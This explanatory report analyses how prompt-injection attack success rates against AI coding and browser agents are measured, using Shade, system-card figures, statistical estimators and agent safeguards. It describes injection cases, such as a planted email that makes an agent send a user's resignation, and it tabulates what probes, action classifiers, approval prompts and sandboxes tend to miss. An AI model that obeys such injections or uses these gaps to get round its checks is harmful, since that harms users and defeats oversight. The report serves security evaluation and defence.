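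OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the attacker gets its reward only when the agent completes a harmful action, such as sending an email or moving money, which may take dozens of steps. OpenAI says the trained attacker found strategies the company's human red team had missed and could direct the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

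OpenAI then trained the browser agent on the attacks that had worked. It didn't publish the attack success rate before or after this training, so its account describes the method but doesn't show how well the agent resists prompt injection. A second test with the same attacker would also be hard to interpret, because the success rate would probably fall and part of the drop could come from the agent having learned to recognise the kinds of attack that attacker produces.

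Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a scenario in which the agent receives an invented conversation where the user has mentioned private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address.

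Google DeepMind's report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), tests Gemini's defences against both non-adaptive and adaptive attacks. Its methods include "best-of-N" attacks, which produce many variants of a payload in the hope that one works. According to SecurityWeek, adaptation raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases but not in the other eight, so adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. Google later trained Gemini 2.5 on injections its automated attackers had generated.

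OpenAI considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Gavish (2026), writing on behalf of Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also says that developers can't solve the problem once and move on.

### What is known about Shade

Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan sells to AI developers and other companies. According to Gray Swan's *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*, Shade draws on more than 1.8 million attack attempts from the company's competitions. It tests a customer's own combination of model, prompts, tools and data, and Gray Swan keeps adding new attacks. Anthropic says Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights.

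Anthropic's system cards link to a Gray Swan page for Shade, but that page, *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet*, describes red-teaming by people. Neither Gray Swan's product pages nor Anthropic's cards explain how Shade rewards a payload, how much compute its training used, or whether it has access to the target's reasoning or only its actions. Outsiders therefore can't compare its strength with that of the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Gray Swan also keeps changing Shade, so two results under that name may come from different versions of the attacker.

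Gray Swan's Zico Kolter has claimed that Shade now breaks models considerably better than people do, according to The Indie Feed's *AI Security* (2026). The claim may be true, but it comes from the company that sells Shade and needs published comparisons to support it.

### From 0% to 57.5%

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Shade's success rate against the model in coding environments was 0% after one attempt and after 200, with and without extended thinking, and even without Anthropic's additional safeguards. In the same test, Opus 4.5 had resisted fairly well and Sonnet 4.5 had done badly. Anthropic called the result a significant improvement.

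By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, released on May 28, the existing version of Shade could not find a successful attack on the company's latest models. So Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger attacker on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, using 40 coding scenarios. They then tested the new attacker on the same scenarios.

The table gives the share of scenarios that each attacker broke within 200 attempts, without safeguards:

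| Model | Attacker | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier Shade | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Shade | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Earlier Shade | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Retrained Shade | 90.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Retrained Shade | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Retrained Shade | 57.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Retrained Shade | 0% | 2.5% |

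The new attacker broke Opus 4.8 with thinking in 23 of the 40 scenarios. This doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is less resistant than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic warns against comparing these results with those in earlier cards. The card has no result for Opus 4.6 against the new attacker, so the two attackers can't be compared directly on the same model in coding.

Anthropic reported such a comparison for computer use. Opus 4.5 with thinking had already reached a 0% attack success rate on that test before the February card, so Anthropic and Gray Swan had switched to a stronger attacker. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 against both attackers. With the stronger one, the success rate within 200 attempts rose from 0% to 78.6% with thinking and from 7.1% to 85.7% without. Most of the model's apparent resistance had therefore come from the weakness of the old attacker.

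This makes the February result for coding much less reassuring. The zero probably showed accurately what the earlier Shade could do, but it was poor evidence about a better attacker. Anthropic adds that the stronger computer-use attacker had been optimised against Claude, and that the test used a simplified scenario in which the agent always encountered the injection. It expects lower success rates in real use.

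Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, may deserve more confidence than Opus 4.6 did. The attacker failed against it with thinking on and broke it in only one of the 40 scenarios with thinking off, while the same attacker broke each of the other three models in more than half the scenarios. But Gray Swan had not trained the attacker on Mythos Preview, and the model resisted attacks less well in computer use. In those tests, an attacker broke it with thinking on in 21.4% of cases within 200 attempts, compared with 7.1% for Opus 4.7.

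### Adaptation, transfer and familiar scenarios

Whether 57.5% is too high or too low depends on what the attacker had practised on. Three conditions affect the rate:

| Condition | Effect on the reported rate |
|---|---|
| The attacker optimised its payloads on the model under test | Raises it, and brings it closer to the worst case |
| The attacker learned on older models and transferred its attacks | Lowers it, because the attacker may miss weaknesses particular to the new model |
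| The test uses the scenarios from the attacker's training | Raises it, compared with a test on unfamiliar scenarios |

Sonnet 4.6 is at a disadvantage here, as it was on the IPI benchmark, because the new Shade had trained on it, so the gap between its 90.0% and Opus 4.8's 57.5% probably exaggerates the difference in resistance. Shade had not trained on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, so comparisons among those three are fairer.

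The share of attacks that still work on another model varies widely. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's competitions, Zou reported that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models. Anthropic's browser tests in the Opus 4.8 card suggest that transfer can change how models rank. Professional red-teamers developed attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the same attacks on other models. With thinking on and no safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 78.3% of the 129 environments for Opus 4.7 and in 62.8% for Opus 4.8.

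In coding, by contrast, a single attempt by Shade succeeded 2.3% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 7.0% against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may be better at resisting attacks in a browser, but we would also expect this reversal if the red-teamers had found weaknesses specific to Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may not capture the weaknesses of Opus 4.8.

For Opus 4.8 in coding, transfer from older models lowers the 57.5% figure and familiar scenarios raise it. Anthropic published nothing to show which effect is larger. The card also says the attacker had 200 attempts to "refine" its attack. If the program changed its payloads in response to Opus 4.8, it was partly adapting to the target, and less would have been lost in transfer. If it drew 200 payloads without using the responses, the test measured only what it had learned from older models.

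A high attack success rate that results from practice can be realistic. Someone attacking a public project can copy the repository, pay for the same coding agent and rehearse on nearly the same scenario until a payload works. Tests that let the attacker know the scenario and optimise against the target reflect this kind of preparation. Someone who posts one payload in thousands of repositories is closer to a test in which attacks are transferred to unfamiliar agents and projects. The first kind of test is therefore more relevant to a team with a valuable public repository, even though it produces a higher attack success rate.

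Developers could measure these effects separately. For example, Anthropic and Gray Swan could train one attacker on older models and another on Opus 4.8, using the same 20 of the 40 scenarios, and then run both on all 40. The difference between the attackers' results would show how much less effective attacks become when they are transferred from older models to Opus 4.8. If the two halves of the scenarios were equally difficult, the difference between results on each half would indicate how much the attackers gain from familiar scenarios.

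## From attempts to a success rate

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives two success rates for each model that Shade attacked in the coding scenarios. Against Opus 4.8, 7.03% of Shade's attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, the figures were 0.56% and 13 of 40. Shade's success rate against the older model was more than twelve times as high when counted by attempt, but less than twice as high when counted by scenario. Both rates come from the same runs, with extended thinking on and additional safeguards off, and differ only in how they count successes.

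### Three rates in symbols

Suppose a tester runs S scenarios with n attempts in each, and cᵢ is the number of successful attempts in scenario i. The two rates in the card are then:

Attempt-level ASR = (sum of all cᵢ) / (S × n)

Scenario-level ASR = (number of scenarios with cᵢ ≥ 1) / S

A scenario that Shade breaks 100 times counts 100 times as much toward the attempt-level rate as one it breaks once, but both count equally toward the scenario-level rate. Because one success is enough to count a scenario as broken, the scenario-level rate can rise but not fall as the number of attempts per scenario, n, increases. It therefore means little unless the developer also states n.

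ASR at k is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts. If each attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Therefore:

ASR at k = average over all scenarios of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, an attacker has a 10% chance of success within ten attempts, 63% within 100 and 87% within 200.

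### Estimating ASR at k

The tester doesn't know pᵢ and has only the recorded successes and failures. Running exactly k attempts per scenario and checking whether any succeeded gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, solved the same problem for a different purpose, which was to measure how often a model writes a correct program within k tries. They generated 200 programs per task, for values of k up to 100, and used all of them in the estimate. For c successes in n attempts, their estimator is:

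1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. C(n − c, k) of the ways to choose k recorded attempts include only failures, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice includes no success. Suppose two of ten attempts succeeded and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them include no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The tester repeats this for every scenario and averages the results.

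Chen and colleagues show that estimating pᵢ as c/n and putting it into the earlier formula gives a biased result, which is too low on average. In this example, the formula gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The bias arises because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p by chance raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

At k = 1, the estimator equals c/n, and its average over scenarios is the attempt-level ASR. At k = n, it equals 1 for every scenario with a success and 0 for the rest, so its average is the scenario-level ASR. Shade's 7.03% and 57.5% (23 of 40) against Opus 4.8 are therefore the two ends of one curve, from k = 1 to k = 200.

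### When later attempts learn from earlier ones

The estimator works if the attempts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists stricter assumptions, namely that every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution and that n is reasonably large relative to k. An attacker who picks payloads at random from a fixed set produces exchangeable attempts, so the estimator suits replayed collections such as the IPI benchmark.

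An attacker that learns does not meet this condition. Suppose a program fails 150 times, discovers what the agent trusts, and then succeeds in all of its last 50 attempts. The estimator gives an ASR at 10 of 95%, because almost every random choice of ten attempts includes a late success, but the program would never have succeeded if it had stopped after ten attempts. The attacker that defeated Data Sentinel improved in roughly this way. If a program stops as soon as it succeeds, the estimator fails for another reason, since every broken scenario has exactly one success, whether it came on the third attempt or the 190th.

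To measure a learning attacker's ASR at k, a tester has to repeat the whole campaign. Each time, the attacker starts from scratch, makes up to k attempts, and either succeeds at least once or fails. This takes many runs, such as 80,000 for ten campaigns of 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card reports the same coding results for that model under the headings "1 attempt" and "200 attempts", and describes the first as the rate for an attacker with a single attempt. But one attempt in each of 40 scenarios can only produce multiples of 2.5%, so 7.03% must be an average over many attempts. If Shade refined its payloads between attempts, its first attempts probably succeeded less often than that. The Opus 5 card uses the headings "Attempts" and "Scenarios", which are accurate whether or not Shade refined its payloads. The 57.5% is also accurate in either case, as the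 result of one campaign of 200 attempts per scenario.

### What equal scenarios would predict

With 40 scenarios and 200 attempts in each, Shade made 8,000 attempts against each model. A success rate of 7.03% is about 562 successes. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent 7.03% chance of success, the probability that all 200 attempts in a scenario would fail would be 0.9297²⁰⁰, or about one in two million. Shade would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in every scenario, but in 17 of the 40 it never did.

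For Opus 5, a 0.56% success rate means about 45 successful attempts. Under the same assumption, each scenario would break with probability 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰, or 67%, so about 27 scenarios would be expected to break. Shade broke 13. Chance would typically move the number of broken scenarios by about three in either direction, so it can't explain a shortfall of 14.

The other models in the two cards show the same pattern:

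| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts | Approximate number | Scenarios expected to break | Scenarios that broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 187 | 40 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 562 | 40 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 45 | 27 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 36 | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 25 | 19 | 7 |

The IPI benchmark has a similar gap. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If all scenarios were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 38%, but the reported rate is 20.0%.

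### Why unequal scenarios break less often

In an invented example, Mara, the maintainer of the date library, tests three agents on ten scenarios. Agent A obeys 5% of injection attempts in every scenario. Agent B obeys half of the attempts in one scenario and none in the other nine. Agent C obeys 1% of attempts in every scenario.

| Agent | ASR at 1 | ASR at 10 | ASR at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5% everywhere | 5% | 40% | 100% |
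| B, 50% in one scenario | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| C, 1% everywhere | 1% | 10% | 87% |

A and B have the same attempt-level ASR, but an attacker with enough attempts breaks all of A's scenarios and only one of B's. After the first success in B's weak scenario, further successes there raise the attempt-level ASR but not the number of broken scenarios. Shade's successes against Opus 4.8 must be similarly concentrated, since all 562 fell in 23 scenarios, an average of about 24 each.

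Anthropic's computer-use results for Opus 5 closely resemble agent B's. With thinking on and safeguards off, Shade succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, we would expect successes in about nine of them. The 0.54% average describes none of them well, since about 7.5% of attempts succeeded in one scenario and none succeeded in the other 13.

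Successes could also cluster in one scenario because Shade happens to find a good idea there and keeps reusing it, even if the scenarios were equally hard at the start. We can't tell from the totals whether this or unequal difficulty is the cause. The order of successes within each scenario would help, because an attacker that learns should succeed more often towards the end.

Agents B and C also show that a ranking can reverse as the number of attempts grows. C looks five times as resistant as B on the first attempt but is far less resistant after 200. Something similar happened with two real models. Shade succeeded three times as often per attempt against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7, yet broke one more scenario on Opus 4.7. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal between two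 jailbreaking methods used on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that was weaker on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

To predict the effect of a larger budget, Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Attempts at the same request are independent once its probability is fixed. The success rate after N attempts can then be estimated from the rate after a smaller number n:

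ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

The parameter α comes from fitting the curve to the recorded successes. When many requests are close to unbreakable, α is small and the success rate climbs slowly. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler baseline was off by 12.04 points.

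Fitting this model to the two published rates for Opus 4.8 gives an α of about 0.19. With that α, five times as many attempts would raise the number of broken scenarios only from 23 to about 27. This is a rough estimate from two numbers, and it assumes an attacker that doesn't learn. A real attacker might use the 800 extra attempts to find a new approach, which would make the estimate too low.

### What zero successes can show

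In the Opus 4.8 card, the retrained Shade broke none of the 40 scenarios against Mythos Preview with thinking on. If the scenarios are a random sample from a larger population of coding situations, and Shade could break a share q of that population within 200 attempts, the chance of drawing 40 scenarios that it can't break is (1 − q)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when q is 7.2%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the scenario-level ASR is about 7%, or one scenario in 14.

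If 7% of coding situations had a weakness that let every attempt succeed, the attempt-level ASR across the population would also be 7%, but Shade could still have drawn 40 situations without the weakness and recorded no successes. Without assumptions about how much the scenarios differ, the 7% bound therefore applies to both rates, and the 200 attempts per scenario do not lower it. Treating the result as zero successes in 8,000 independent trials would wrongly give an upper bound of about 0.04%.

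The bound also assumes random sampling, but people chose or designed these 40 situations, and nobody has a list of all the situations in which coding agents meet attackers. A team whose repository differs from these 40 in some important way can't assume that the bound applies to it.

The textbook formula gives a worse answer for zero. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a rate r from N cases is the square root of r(1 − r)/N. At r = 0 the standard error is also 0, so the formula implies complete certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such formulas on simulated data with known true rates and found that, even with 100 cases, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian calculation. For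 zero broken scenarios in 40, a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely gives an upper bound of 7.0%.

These are the two-sided 95% Wilson intervals for the models with thinking on and safeguards off:

| Model | Broken scenarios | Scenario-level ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 of 40 | 57.5% | 42.2% to 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 of 40 | 32.5% | 20.1% to 48.0% |
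| Claude Mythos 5 | 8 of 40 | 20.0% | 10.5% to 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 8.7% to 32.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |

### Why 8,000 attempts are not 8,000 observations

Attempts in the same scenario share a user task, a repository, a place for the payload and a harmful goal. If the first 50 fail, the next will probably fail too, so each new attempt adds less information than one in a new scenario would. Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that takes them into account:

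clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/N²) × sum over pairs in the same cluster of (s − r)(s′ − r))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the total number of attempts, r is the overall rate, and s and s′ are the scores (0 or 1) of two attempts in the same scenario, with each pair counted in both orders. If scores within a scenario tend to be alike, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage.

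If Shade's 8,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 are treated as independent, the 7.03% success rate has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Clustering the attempts by scenario raises the margin to at least 1.9 points, because 17 of the 40 scenarios had no successes. That minimum assumes the successes were spread evenly over the other 23. If a few scenarios produced most of them, the margin could be above seven points. The cards don't give the number of successes in each scenario, so readers can't calculate the exact margin.

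More attempts per scenario would barely reduce this margin. Miller splits the variance of an average score into randomness within each question and differences between questions. Repeating a question reduces only the first part, which is already tiny after 200 attempts, so a developer who wants a more precise attempt-level rate needs more scenarios. More attempts can still help show what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

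Confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors can still be too narrow when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found this in small tests, and Shade's computer-use test has only 14 clusters.

### Is the difference between two models real?

The slight overlap between the intervals for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 doesn't settle whether Opus 5 is more resistant. Both models faced the same scenarios, so the best comparison is scenario by scenario, as Miller recommends. By this measure, only scenarios where an attack succeeded against one model and failed against the other help determine which is more resistant.

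If all 13 scenarios that broke Opus 5 also broke Opus 4.8, then 10 scenarios broke only Opus 4.8 and none broke only Opus 5. Two equally resistant models would produce a split that lopsided about once in 500 tests. If no scenario broke both models, then 23 broke only Opus 4.8 and 13 broke only Opus 5, and equally resistant models would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since models tend to fail on the same scenarios. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing which scenarios broke each model.

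Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are harder to tell apart. Even in the case most favourable to finding a difference, five scenarios broke only Opus 5 and none broke only Mythos 5. If the two models were equally resistant, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Anthropic describes Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 as all having low rates within a narrow range, which is reasonable.

Some apparent findings in the cards are noise. When Anthropic switched on its probes, the detectors that check tool results, the number of coding scenarios in which at least one attack on Mythos 5 succeeded rose from 8 to 11. Over the same runs, the share of attempts that succeeded fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from about 36 attempts to 33. The probes are very unlikely to have made three more scenarios vulnerable. A scenario in which one attempt in 200 succeeds on average still has a 37% chance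 of having no successes in 200 attempts, so scenarios near that rate can switch between broken and unbroken from one run to the next.

With 14 computer-use scenarios, each one accounts for 7.1 percentage points of the scenario-level rate. Anthropic points this out in the Opus 4.8 card, where the rate with thinking rose from 50.0% to 57.1% after safeguards were added. The whole increase came from one scenario, which went from zero successes in 200 attempts to one. In the Opus 5 card, the attempt-level rate without thinking in the same kind of test rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with probes, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts. Anthropic says this can't be distinguished from noise. The cards still highlight the best and second-best scores in each table, with a note that the highlighting ignores the margin of error.

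### When two success rates can be compared

Better error bars don't make two attack success rates (ASRs) comparable if the rates measure different quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the NeurIPS conference, makes this argument and treats an ASR as an estimate of some true probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker has, what information and resources the attacker can use, and how the tester combines several attempts into one result. A developer who reports only "ASR" leaves most of these unspecified.

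They consider a comparison sound if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each published rate measures its probability accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

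Their main example of such a failure comes from jailbreaking. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for its new method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack. To test the new method, the study sampled eight answers to each request under each of 49 settings, picked the most promising of these 392 answers, and counted the attack as successful if that answer was harmful. For GCG, it sampled one answer. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 392 tries succeeds at least once 98% of the time, so much of the gap could have come from the number of tries.

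Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment, varying how random the model's output was. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% across most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with randomness. More randomness had made some requests less likely to succeed and moved others from almost no chance to a small one. This reverses the effect in Mara's example, because spreading the same average over more requests raises the success rate over many attempts. In another test, they repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

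Measurement validity can fail even when two tests have the same design. Suppose a judge correctly detects a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report:

Expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's labels produce a measured rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Checking a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and they recommend reporting its errors separately for each system and each attack method.

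False alarms matter even more at the low rates in recent system cards. If a judge wrongly flagged one failed attempt in a thousand, a model that never obeyed an injection would have an attempt-level rate of only 0.1%. But each scenario gets 200 attempts, so 18% of scenarios would appear broken, or about seven of 40, which is as many as Shade broke against Sonnet 5. Anthropic describes a programmatic check for its browser test but doesn't explain how it scored the coding test, so readers can't rule out such errors.

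Chouldechova et al. argued in a 2024 workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, that success rates generally shouldn't be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper's conditions are more useful because some comparisons meet the first one. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same 40 scenarios and the same number of attempts, and their rates combine attempts in the same way. The main weakness of this comparison is that Shade's training on older models may have transferred less well to Opus 5 than to Opus 4.8.

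Comparing one model's 7.03% with another's 57.5% would be a mistake even if both faced the same attacker, because the first is a percentage of attempts and the second is a percentage of scenarios.

Success rates for different numbers of attempts can still show which of two models is more resistant if the model with the lower rate faced more attempts. On the IPI benchmark, one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5, and giving Sol's attacker 15 attempts would only widen the gap.

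### Which rate answers which question

The attempt-level ASR is the natural starting point for a payload that many agents will each read once. Anthropic warns that one payload on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker needn't choose a target. If 10,000 agents each read one injection and the rates from the coding test applied, about 56 would follow the injection if they ran Opus 5, or 703 if they ran Opus 4.8. Each agent's owner would face a risk of 0.56% or 7.03% from that encounter, but the attacker, who may need only one victim, would be almost certain to succeed with either model.

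These totals are averages over Shade's payloads and scenarios, and a single real payload could succeed far more or less often. If the same text reaches thousands of similar agents, their outcomes will be alike, so the attacker may get no victims or hundreds. An attacker who tests several payloads first and posts the best one should do better than the average. For a known payload, the relevant figure is its success rate in the situations where agents will encounter it.

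A team that expects someone to target its repository should look at ASR at k, with k set to the number of attempts the attacker can make. At 200 attempts, the scenario-level rate for Opus 5 is 32.5%, which is the chance that Shade breaks a scenario picked at random from the 40. The probability for the team's own repository could be close to zero or much higher than that average. The team can't work it out from the published rate, so it would need to test its own agent.

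Whether 200 attempts is realistic depends on where the attacker makes them. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the project notices and blocks the attacker with probability d. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is then p / (p + d − pd). If d is 5%, an attacker has about a 10% chance when p is 0.56%, and about a 60% chance when p is 7.03%. Without detection, the chances of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts would be 67% and almost 100%.

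An attacker who rehearses on a private copy avoids detection but then needs a payload that works again on the real project. The 13 scenarios broken against Opus 5 averaged only three or four successes in 200 attempts, so a payload that worked once in rehearsal might well fail on the real project. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, uses a stricter measure that suits this case. It counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, so the expected rate is the average of pᵢᵏ. A payload that works half the time has only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts, while one that works 95% of the time has a 77% chance. Developers could replay each successful payload several times and publish this rate too, which would show how many of the broken scenarios an attacker could exploit with a single post.

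## Testing the whole product with its safeguards switched on

Shade's 0.56% success rate against Claude Opus 5 comes from a test of the model with additional safeguards off. A programmer who installs Claude Code gets the model inside a harness that also screens what the model reads and checks what it tries to do. In a test of that whole product, an attack succeeds only if it gets past the model and every safeguard, so the success rate should be lower. That rate would apply only to the version tested, because a developer can change a safeguard without changing the model.

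### What each safeguard inspects

A probe is a small detector, trained on the model's internal representations, that looks for injections in incoming web pages, files and tool outputs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that when the probe flags something, Claude receives it with a warning, so the defense still depends on Claude acting on that warning.

An action classifier checks the model's next action before it runs. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and for actions that don't fit the user's request. If it blocks one, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Some actions, including reading and searching files, skip the classifier. In auto mode, Anthropic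 suspends very broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier too.

When auto mode came out in March 2026, its classifier by default blocked mass deletions in cloud storage and transfers of sensitive data to outside addresses, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*. It allowed edits to files in the project folder and the installation of software the project already listed. Codex's counterpart, auto-review, has a narrower job. It evaluates requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as a command that needs permissions beyond the sandbox, according to OpenAI's description, quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation.

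Approval prompts leave the decision to the user. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced the command in one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. After 50 or more prompts, testers refused only about 5% of the time. None of their own code was at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But Claude Code users also approve most permission prompts, 97% according to Anthropic's usage data.

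A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, whatever the reason for the command. Willison wrote in March that he trusted such deterministic limits much more than protections that rely on AI. But they can't prevent harm within the area a command is allowed to reach. A sandbox would have allowed the five-minute delay in NVIDIA's test, because adding the delay only required editing the project. Sandboxes also have security flaws, and the AI Now Institute cites two vulnerabilities reported in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026.

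| Safeguard | What it inspects or limits | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Text that tools return | Instructions that read like ordinary documentation |
| Action classifier | Actions the model requests | Harm that results from several ordinary actions |
| Approval prompt | An action, as described to a person | Anything the person approves out of habit |
| Sandbox | Access to files and the network | Damage inside the permitted area |

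In Mara's project, the stranger wanted the agent to add his name to a list, which takes one edit to a project file. The classifier allowed such edits by default at launch, and a sandbox has to allow them for the agent to fix bugs, so only the model and the probe could be expected to stop the attack. If the hidden comment had told the agent to send an access token to the stranger's server, the classifier or a sandbox without network access could also have stopped it.

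### Shade's coding attacks with safeguards on

Anthropic ran Shade's coding attacks with and without its additional safeguards. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 give these rates with extended thinking on:

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 68% |
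| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% |

The safeguards stopped about 395 of the successful attempts against Opus 4.8 and about 31 of those against Opus 5. The evidence that they help is stronger for Opus 4.8. Each scenario had 200 attempts, so the whole drop for Opus 5 could have come from one scenario that the safeguards happened to cover well. The drop for Mythos 5 is too small to show any effect. Perhaps the few attacks that still work on Mythos 5 look so unlike injections that a probe misses them too, but this can't be confirmed from the totals.

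The newer model made more difference than the safeguards. Opus 5 without safeguards had a lower attack success rate than Opus 4.8 with them, although Shade was trained on older models, which may have favoured Opus 5. The safeguards added in the Opus 5 card's tests were probes, so its figures are of little use for judging the action classifier.

### The cost of blocking more

Detectors like these usually give each text a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text, a trade-off the Opus 4.8 card describes. The 2.09% rate therefore depends on both how good Anthropic's detectors are and how many false alarms it was willing to accept. Another developer could report a lower rate by flagging almost everything, but the false alarms would make its agent tiresome to use.

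False alarms matter more because real attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack in every 3.3 million items on GitHub. A probe that wrongly flagged one harmless item in a thousand would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each real attack. Many would probably come from instructions that projects had written for their own agents, since the study's screening model also flagged such instructions by mistake. A false alarm does little harm if the model takes the warning into account and continues, but one that triggers a block can stop the work.

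Anthropic has reported that auto mode's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones (cited in Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*). Even a 0.4% false positive rate can add up, because an agent can take hundreds of actions in a session. If the errors were independent, a session with 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. At Gusto, a company that sells payroll software, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

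The miss rate depends heavily on which actions the testers choose. Ji and colleagues tested the classifier on 253 actions in tasks where the limits of the user's permission were ambiguous, and it missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. That test had no attacker, so the figure isn't an attack success rate.

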